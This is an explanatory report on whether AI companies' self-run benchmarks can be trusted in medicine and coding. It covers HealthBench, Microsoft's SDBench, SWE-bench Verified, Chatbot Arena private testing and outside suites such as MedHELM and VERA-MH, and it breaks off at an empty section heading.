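# Outside benchmarks as a check on AI companies that test their own models in high-stakes fields

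## The case for tests that AI companies do not write themselves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, usually publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. In medicine, law and computer security, a hospital or law firm may have little other evidence to judge the model by. Very often the company that built the model also chose the test, ran it or reported the result, which this report calls self-evaluation. Some physicians and computer scientists want a third-party benchmark instead, which a body outside the company writes and controls. Others want a multi-institution suite, to which several separate organisations contribute tasks, data or graders.

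People have made this case most directly about health, where chatbots already give advice to the public and a wrong answer can injure someone.

### One question and its marking scheme

Suppose one item (a single question, case or conversation) in a medical advice benchmark is a message from a 67-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. He hit his head on a cupboard door yesterday and has had a headache since. He asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen. A physician then writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer must and must not contain and assigns points to each.

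| What the answer does | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the man to get medical help today, because a head injury on a blood thinner can cause bleeding inside the skull | +10 |
| Advises against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin | +7 |
| Names warning signs such as vomiting, confusion or drowsiness | +3 |
| Reassures him that the headache is normal and can wait | −8 |

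A model politely replies that ibuprofen and warfarin do not mix, suggests paracetamol, and lists vomiting and confusion as warning signs, but adds that a headache after a knock is nothing to worry about. It gains 7 and 3 points for the sound advice and loses 8 for the reassurance, which leaves 2 points out of a possible 20, or 10%. Its pharmacology is correct, but the reply could lead to the man's death.

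Marking thousands of such replies by hand takes physicians a lot of time, so most projects use a model grader, another AI model that reads the conversation, the reply and the rubric and marks which criteria the reply meets. Ordinary software then adds up the points.

The score depends heavily on who wrote the rubric. If the physician had been thinking only about drug interactions, the rubric might have contained only the line on ibuprofen, and the same dangerous reply would have scored 100%. This is a blind spot, a kind of failure that a test cannot reveal because its writers did not include it. A broader worry is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability or risk it is supposed to measure. For example, a model could do well on a thousand tidy written questions and still respond badly to a frightened person.

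### OpenAI's HealthBench

OpenAI published HealthBench (Arora et al.) in May 2025. It works much like the example above, but on a far larger scale. The company recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

A language model wrote most of the conversations, based on situations that physicians had listed as worth testing. Others came from sessions in which physicians tried to make chatbots fail, and from a Google collection of health questions that people type into search engines. The themes include emergencies, questions that lack crucial information, and advice for places where the usual drugs or equipment are unavailable.

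GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, does the grading. OpenAI checked its grades against those of physicians on a smaller set of 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. The model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

OpenAI reported that o3, then its strongest model, scored 60%. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 54%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52%, and OpenAI's own GPT-4o, from the year before, scored 32%. OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies, and those written without AI help scored below the newer models' replies. Physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models. However, doctors do not normally write long chat messages, and a rubric that rewards completeness will favour models that can produce several paragraphs in seconds.

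OpenAI made HealthBench with reasonable care and released its conversations, rubrics and grading code, so anyone can rerun it. Publishing this material also risks contamination, which is the exposure of a model to test items or close copies of them before the test. HealthBench is also hard to classify. When OpenAI scores Gemini, it is an outsider to the company that built the model, but it is also a competitor, so it lacks independence, meaning freedom from money, jobs, ownership or access that depends on the result.

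### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft took its cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so it did not decide what the right answers were. The journal publishes edited transcripts of conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, where an expert physician reasons through a real patient's history and early test results and then commits to a diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study that used the same series, describes the cases as puzzles that end in a definitive diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

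The company decided nearly every step between the patient's case and the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turned 304 of these cases into a question-and-answer simulation called SDBench. The player, human or machine, gets a two- or three-sentence summary of the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or name a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only what the player asks for. When a player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, and players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track.

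Another model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft had physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, and they flagged eight as potentially problematic. Its in-house physicians also re-scored 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, mostly because they thought it too strict. These results are reassuring, but the physicians who checked the Judge worked for Microsoft, whose own system was being tested.

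That system is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading theory while another objects to expensive tests. OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases with only a bare prompt. The same model solved 81.9% inside MAI-DxO, and 85.5% in the most elaborate arrangement, with several panels working in parallel. These are differences in test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and settings used to test a model. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* publicized the 85.5% figure.

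The human side of the comparison matters just as much. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. The physicians worked through a text chat, spent about 12 minutes on each case, and got 20% right. The researchers told them not to use search engines or any other outside source. The ban was reasonable because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer, but doctors do look things up in ordinary practice.

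Microsoft then changed this condition. On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of the study, which the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO identified 83% of the complex cases, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which is consistent with their score with references. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, told Korean readers that it was up to 3.7 times as accurate, which is consistent with the physicians' score without references.

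No version of the study compared the system with the specialists, often working in teams, who would normally handle such cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the benchmark could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. The *Science* paper added a separate set of emergency department cases, which are somewhat closer to ordinary medicine. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases and physicians scored 47%.

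Models may also have seen the test cases in training. Microsoft hid the 56 most recent cases from its own developers until the design was final, and most of them had appeared after the training data of the models then under test ended. These cases were close to a private test set, which is kept from the developers of the models being tested, but the journal had already published them. This protection weakens as newer models are trained on more recent data. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the best results in the *Science* study came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and training data for models that recent could well include cases from 2024 and 2025.

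### What a benchmark is not

A clinical trial follows patients and compares what happens to them with and without a treatment or tool. A benchmark scores answers to set tasks and does not measure whether patients recover. An audit checks an organisation's records and processes against a standard, and the auditor may never look at the model's answers.

Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* reports that the company's processes are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. This certification is evidence about management, but a company could hold it while its chatbot gave poor advice about head injuries.

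Trials that measure how patients fare are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Three of the 1,357 had undergone a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the cleared devices are not chatbots, but the shortage of trials helps explain why people rely so heavily on benchmark scores. Some researchers are studying the harder question of whether AI tools benefit patients. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reported on one such study, in which medical workers in Nairobi used an AI tool to check their work. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston use MAI-DxO while researchers compare its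 assessments with those of physicians.

### The argument of March 2026

Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess, has asked for a trusted third party to provide benchmarks that all sides agree are meaningful and that the AI labs can hold themselves to. Grace Huckins reported his comments in *MIT Technology Review* on 30 March 2026.

Rodman does not oppose the technology. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a study Rodman helped lead, in which an AI model matched or beat attending physicians at the early decision points of real emergency cases. The team gave the model the messy records without cleaning them up. Rodman also has some connection to the industry through the hospital, which is Microsoft's partner in the planned MAI-DxO study and has worked with Google on a study of its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE.

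*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes adoption by a research community in its definition of a benchmark. Anyone can write a set of questions and a scoring rule, but it is harder to persuade OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and a few hundred sceptical clinicians to accept the same set. Until they do, a company with a bad score can reply that the test was a poor one.

Karan Singhal, who leads health AI work at OpenAI and co-wrote HealthBench, favoured evaluation by outsiders in the same article but doubted that a single academic group could build the one definitive test. Singhal has an obvious interest here, because a definitive outside test would replace OpenAI's own. The doubt is still reasonable, since HealthBench took 262 physicians and few university departments could assemble as many. But it applies only to one group working alone, and someone who shares it might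 just as well conclude that several institutions should build the test together.

Nigam Shah of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind the medical test suite MedHELM, was more resigned. He told the magazine that academics cannot stop a company from releasing a product, but they can find the funding for a benchmark. Outsiders already test what companies release, as a team at Mount Sinai in New York did with OpenAI's ChatGPT Health.

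Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) reach Rodman's position by analogy. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, they compare an AI company that evaluates its own products to a firm that audits its own accounts or a drug maker that approves its own drugs. They work with Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The drug comparison also supports their position less than they want, because drug makers design, pay for and run most of the trials of their own products before a regulator examines the data and decides. Under a similar system, AI companies could keep doing the testing, and the effort could go into checking it.

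### Four premises

The proposal for several outside institutions rests on four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. What companies report about their own models is unreliable, or outsiders cannot check it.
2. People outside the companies can build valid tests.
3. Several outside institutions miss less than one.
4. Published scores change what companies claim.

HealthBench and SDBench make it harder to argue that AI companies' reports on their own models are simply dishonest. OpenAI released its test publicly, and Nori and colleagues described the weaknesses of theirs in detail. But even an honest company has to make choices that can affect how well its model appears to perform. Outsiders can rerun HealthBench, but they can't see which other tests OpenAI ran and left out. In SDBench, physicians' scores rose from 22% to 36% when Microsoft let them look things up.

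Whether outsiders can build valid tests depends partly on expertise and partly on money. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that regulators rarely have the specialist knowledge to write the criteria themselves, which leaves hospitals, universities and professional bodies to write them. OpenAI would look for physicians to hire in these same places.

The case for having many institutions write tests is that they may overlook different things. A neurologist would be unlikely to leave the head injury out of the warfarin rubric, but a pharmacist might. Medicine has a related practice called external validation, which means testing a system on data or users from places that played no part in building it. However, adding institutions helps only to the extent that their oversights differ, and physicians who trained on the same textbooks may all forget the same thing.

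Shah's remark bears on the claim about published scores. Wohnig and colleagues cite the SAT, the GRE and the bar exam as models for testing AI. But a law graduate who fails the bar exam cannot practise, and no comparable rule keeps a low-scoring chatbot off the market. Under Rodman's wording, the labs would be responsible for holding themselves to the result. An outside benchmark could still be useful if they did not, because a hospital can use the scores to choose between two products even if neither company changes its advertising.

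## What a company can choose when it scores its own model

A company that tests its own model decides which benchmark to report, which items to leave out, what tools and prompts to give the model, how many attempts to count, which version of the model to submit, and which results to publish. Each decision can raise the score without anyone reporting a false number.

Coding offers a fuller record of these decisions than medicine does, because the largest AI companies reported scores on the same public coding test for well over a year. That test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and it has to edit the code to fix it. Software tests that the model cannot see then check the edit. This scoring needs no rubric or model grader, so it should leave less room for judgement than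 HealthBench does.

### Which benchmark to report

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty tasks from an older collection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has since stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. The company also found that leading models could recite some of the published fixes, a sign of contamination.

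The engineers looked only at tasks that o3 found hard, so the audit means that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, rather than most of them, were very hard or impossible to solve fairly. That should have kept scores below roughly 84%. Yet Vals AI, an outside testing company, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page as of 1 September 2026. Either many of the faulty tasks were solvable after all, or models had seen the answers.

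OpenAI therefore had good grounds for dropping SWE-bench Verified. But it could also choose when to look for faults in the test, and a company has more reason to look once its own scores have stopped rising quickly. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified for later models, so a customer comparing the two companies could no longer rely on one shared coding score.

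In medicine, OpenAI already reports results on its own benchmark, HealthBench, and Microsoft does the same with SDBench. A company can also pay someone else to write a benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) points out that OpenAI did this with the mathematics test FrontierMath.

### Dropped tasks, tools and prompts

Even while the companies were all reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, they ran the benchmark differently. Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It averaged 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned back on, and 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards and averaged 4 runs. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3.

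Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced state-of-the-art performance on the benchmark above a bar chart and referred readers to an appendix for the setup, so few would have noticed it.

The missing tasks have only a small effect on scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists by name the 23 tasks the company omitted because they would not run on its computers. It reports that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% at worst, if all 23 counted as failures. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons. Its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that the omission would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, and could never shift a score by more than 3.2 points. Dropping a few broken tasks is therefore a poor way to inflate a score, but it makes ranking two companies unwise when their scores are only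 a point or two apart.

Tools and prompts can have a larger effect. Anthropic has written that the same model's scores on the benchmark can vary significantly with the software around it. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own setup, including the tools, the computing environment and the limits on how much text a model could use. Scores rose so much that it reran key models and took the old results off its default chart. Reiter (2025), who blogs about AI evaluation, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran the test on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark, but concedes that the company's changes to the setup could perhaps be justified.

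Even the way a company extracts a model's answers can affect the score. The GPT-4.1 announcement includes scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI used another model, instead of simple text matching, to pick out the chosen answer from each reply. It disclosed in a footnote that this made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's score but raised the older GPT-4o's from about 46% to 54%. The results table still lists GPT-4o at 46.0%, next to 66.3% for GPT-4.1. If OpenAI had used the newer method for both, the new model's lead would have been about 12 points instead of 20.

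An outside tester can remove much of this variation by giving every model the same setup. SWE-bench has a "bash only" comparison in which each model works through a plain command line, and Vals AI also tested its top three models with a single setup. Companies can fairly object that they train models to work with particular tools, so a plain setup may understate what customers get. A tester could address this by publishing scores for both the plain setup and the company's own.

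### Number of attempts

Averaging a score over more runs makes it steadier but not higher on average. Anthropic's changes between 5 and 25 runs therefore probably did little to make its models look better. Switching reasoning on or off is much more likely to have affected the scores.

Scores go up when a system makes several attempts and submits only the most promising one. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built CodeMonkeys, a system that uses extra computing time on each task and then selects among candidate edits. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified. When Anthropic reported its own results for an updated version of that model, no system had passed 50%. The researchers then pooled edits from several of the best existing systems, selected among those, and reached 66.2%.

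Voting has a similar effect on tests with a single correct answer. OpenAI reported o1 scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, based on a majority vote over 64 answers. For o3 it used 8 answers, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the vote and given the model tools. Microsoft's parallel panels of simulated doctors also raised its score through extra attempts.

These choices are acceptable if the product works the same way as the model did in the test. But a hospital that pays for one answer to each question should not expect the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers.

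### Picking the best of ten versions

Near the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a model that are about equally good. If it tests them all and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck.

Suppose there are ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and a benchmark of 500 items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

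√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points.

A single version will usually score between 68% and 72%. If the errors in the ten scores are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true value. A company that reports the highest score will therefore report about 73% for a model whose accuracy is 70%. With 27 versions, the gain would be about 4 points.

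In practice the errors are not independent, because all ten versions are tested on the same 500 items. Part of the 2-point error comes from the choice of items. If the benchmark happens to include many easy ones, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help one version beat another.

For example, suppose every version always solves the same 300 items, always fails the same 100, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 100. Each version still has a true accuracy of 70%, but their scores can differ only on the 100 uncertain items, where the chance error is about 5 items, or 1 point. Reporting the best of ten then adds about 1.5 points instead of 3. If all ten versions gave the same result on every item, reporting the best would add nothing.

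Averaging five runs for each version shrinks the gain further. The chance error in the example falls to about 0.45 points, and the best of ten versions gains about 0.7 points. Even a gain this small can change a ranking, since the top three models on Vals AI's page scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a question, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, much like a chess rating. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes the ranking as one of the most influential in the field, with billions of dollars of investment depending on it.

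*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, which allowed them to count the unreleased models each company was testing under false names. Meta had 27 on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 including the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from universities. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

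To estimate how much this could help, Singh and colleagues simulated a company with many model versions of similar quality. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for only 10 versions in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes against its rival.

They also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same small model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

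LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the size of the gain. It estimates that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which would mean less than two extra wins per hundred votes. The gain then fades because users keep voting on the released model. LMArena also points out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margins of error, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. In its view, helping companies find their best model is part of a good benchmark's purpose.

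LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. The 100-point figure comes from a simulation, and the margins of error for the scores of 1,059 and 1,097 overlap slightly. But those wide margins also support Singh and colleagues' case, since a company can exploit chance differences between versions by publishing only the best score. The defence that new votes correct the error applies only to a benchmark that keeps collecting data. HealthBench and SWE-bench Verified have fixed items, so a lucky score on either stays until someone runs the test again.

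Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. LMArena was defending its own ranking, but it accepted part of the criticism. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

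Private testing may also teach companies what Arena users like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. They also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people. That is a reasonable doubt about the size of the effect, but practice on the site's own prompts probably gives some advantage.

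### Llama 4 and models that customers never receive

Choosing the best of several versions doesn't harm customers if the company releases the version it tested. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Surge AI, which is not neutral because it sells data and evaluation services to AI companies, describes the Arena version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. People voting quickly between two replies may well reward that style.

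Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Switching models is a more serious problem than a lucky score, because a customer may read a list of strong scores that no single model achieved.

The same choice arises in safety testing, where a company may want a low score. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and they add safeguards that make the model refuse such requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, criticises companies that publish results only for models with the safeguards on. A model tested this way can look less dangerous than it would be if a user got around the safeguards.

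### When an outsider repeats the test

Epoch AI found little sign that companies inflate their published scores on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself and compared the developer's score with its own.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
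| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The Mistral figure came from an outside tester whose result the company had endorsed, so it is weak evidence about self-evaluation. Six of the other seven companies reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, but the average difference across the seven was only about 1 point, which chance could easily produce.

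This is good evidence that AI companies do not make up their results. They know that an outsider with a modest budget can catch a false score on a well-known public test.

Epoch AI's comparison could have missed small differences because its standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points. A reported score had to be off by about 4 to 6 points to count as significantly different, so a company could have gained 3 points by publishing the best of ten versions and still passed. Epoch AI also looked at only one test and one model from each company, and it says the result may not hold for other benchmarks.

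In the table, Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score differed from the one Meta reported by no more than chance allows, even though Meta had sent a different version of the model to Chatbot Arena. Repeating a published test can show whether a company reported that result accurately, but not whether it chose a suitable test or ran others that it did not report.

Checks like this are also uncommon. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers can rarely compare two sources. That party was often an outside leaderboard rather than the company, so the figure does not show how common self-evaluation is.

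When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, which looks much better, because Epoch AI ran its own tests under controlled conditions. The 181 cases include scores from different setups, and Reuel and colleagues' threshold does not account for chance. In a broader count of every model and benchmark with more than one reporter, only 7.2% differed by that much.

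The same researchers looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's replies. In 180 cases where both the company and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of these settings on average and the companies' entries contained none. Some companies may have described their settings in a footnote that never reached the database, as OpenAI did with its list of omitted tasks. Even so, outsiders would struggle to repeat most published tests exactly, whoever ran them.

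### Results that companies leave out

Outsiders cannot count the results a company keeps to itself, but researchers can list the subjects it might be expected to cover and see which are missing.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared how thoroughly developers and outsiders reported on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance across groups of people, and environmental costs. They read 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each from 0, for no mention, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

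That gap somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, so those sources were bound to cover them, while a developer's report got a zero for each subject it skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a report gave, not how good the evaluation was. Comparisons among the developers are fairer. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French company Mistral 0.32.

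Changes over time are more telling, because a company that used to publish something evidently knows how to measure it. Meta described its bias testing in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The average score for this reporting across all developers was 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025.

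The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that build models. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and explained that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another admitted to playing down bias because of the political climate. A third complained that good tests do not exist for most of these subjects, a more innocent explanation that is probably true of some of them. The interviews make it hard to attribute all the gaps to oversight, though ten are too few to establish how common each motive is.

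Two other surveys cover safety more directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares a small group of models and finds that their capability scores are close together, while their safety results and disclosures vary much more. Its comparison is at most a rough illustration, because 13 of its 70 basic entries are estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what companies have promised to publish. It gave one company 64% for openness about its evaluation results. That company had promised to share relevant evaluations publicly, but it reserved the right to protect commercially sensitive information and to decide for itself what counted as sensitive.

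Outside benchmarks can fill some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias or for bad medical advice, and Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that outsiders already do much of the most thorough work on bias. But benchmarks can't show how much electricity a company used to train a model or how it treated the people who labelled its data, because only the company has those records. One of the developers interviewed said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, if they affect business results or "if regulation forces us".

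## Building a test that experts accept as meaningful

An outside benchmark can substitute for a company's own only if its scores measure what readers think they measure. Its developers must decide which use of the model to test, list the tasks involved, collect cases and write rubrics. They must then check that experts agree on what a good answer is, that the model grader's scores match the experts', and that high scores predict good results when people use the model.

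Two health benchmarks have gone through most of these steps, but neither has yet completed the final check. MedHELM is a broad suite of medical tests, and VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide.

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the suite. Most of them work at Stanford University's medical school or its hospital system, Stanford Health Care. Others belong to the Stanford centre behind HELM, an earlier suite for language models in general, or to eHealth Africa Clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Eight list an affiliation with Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which built three of the nine models in the main comparison. MedHELM is therefore an outside test with some ties to the industry.

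### Deciding what to test

A model that drafts notes for a doctor to correct needs different abilities from one that advises a patient at home. For years, the usual test for both was a set of exam questions. Leading models now score about 99% on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, so the test barely distinguishes them. Bedi and colleagues cite an earlier review of language model evaluations in health care, which found that 64% concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis and only 5% used real patient records.

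To get closer to daily work, the MedHELM team and one clinician sorted the tasks in that review into a list of 98, under 21 subcategories and five broad categories. They surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions. The clinicians assigned 96.7% of the subcategories to the category the researchers intended and rated the list's completeness 4.21 out of 5 on average. The team used the clinicians' 107 comments to expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. The finished suite has 37 benchmarks.

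| Category | Example of a task | Benchmarks | Models' average scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Check for drug interactions | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | Write a discharge summary | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | Draft a reply to a patient's message | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research assistance | Screen patients for a clinical trial | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
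| Administration and workflow | Generate billing codes | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The 96.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the category names are clear, but a clinician will file "overseeing financial activities" under administration whether or not a language model should do it. The completeness rating is more relevant, although it is harder to notice what is missing from a long list than to judge what is on it. The comments were probably the most useful part of the survey, since the list grew by 23 tasks afterwards.

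A test can also cover a field thoroughly and still miss what its users need most. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that compared clinicians' stated needs with the clinical benchmarks available in 2023. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. MedHELM's administrative tests fill part of this gap, but its coverage is thin in places because 15 of its 22 subcategories contain only one benchmark.

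Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms of benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. Because they searched specifically for criticisms, their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

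*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has a much narrower purpose. It tests only whether a chatbot responds safely to suicide risk, not whether it helps anyone recover. This narrow scope makes the score easier to interpret, provided nobody presents it as a measure of mental health support in general. Most of the researchers work at Spring Health, a mental health care company.

### Collecting the cases

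MedHELM combines 19 existing benchmarks, five that the team made from existing medical datasets, and 13 new ones, 12 of which use health records. Stanford Health Care supplied private data for tasks that no public dataset covered, such as deciding where to send a referral. Partners elsewhere provided mental health counselling data from India and care plans from Nigeria. Fourteen of the benchmarks are private, seven require approval for access, and 16 are public.

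In one public benchmark, a model reads a note about a 70-year-old woman on a ventilator in intensive care and has to calculate a standard organ failure score. Real notes are full of abbreviations and contradictions that invented cases rarely reproduce.

But real data can also contain accidental clues. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed very good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays but was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%. A radiologist checking the images one at a time could have found every label correct, because the flaw was in the collection as a whole.

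The VERA-MH team has a language model play the user, following a profile that clinicians helped write, because asking volunteers to act out realistic conversations with people in crisis would be slow, expensive and ethically difficult. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an early version with ten profiles. Three language models each played every profile, in a total of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

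Clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic in how they presented their problems and somewhat realistic in how they wrote. Their ratings of a user's suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, but their ratings of how openly the user disclosed it matched only 36.5% of the time. The mismatch on disclosure is more worrying, because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. The mismatches went in both directions about equally, so the conversations were not easier overall than intended. But a user's assigned profile alone is a poor guide to which conversations tested whether a chatbot could recognise hints.

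Belli and colleagues have since expanded the set to 100 profiles. These mainly reflect people in the United States, and the test exists only in English. The early version also left out anyone under 18, although many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support.

### Writing rubrics and answer keys

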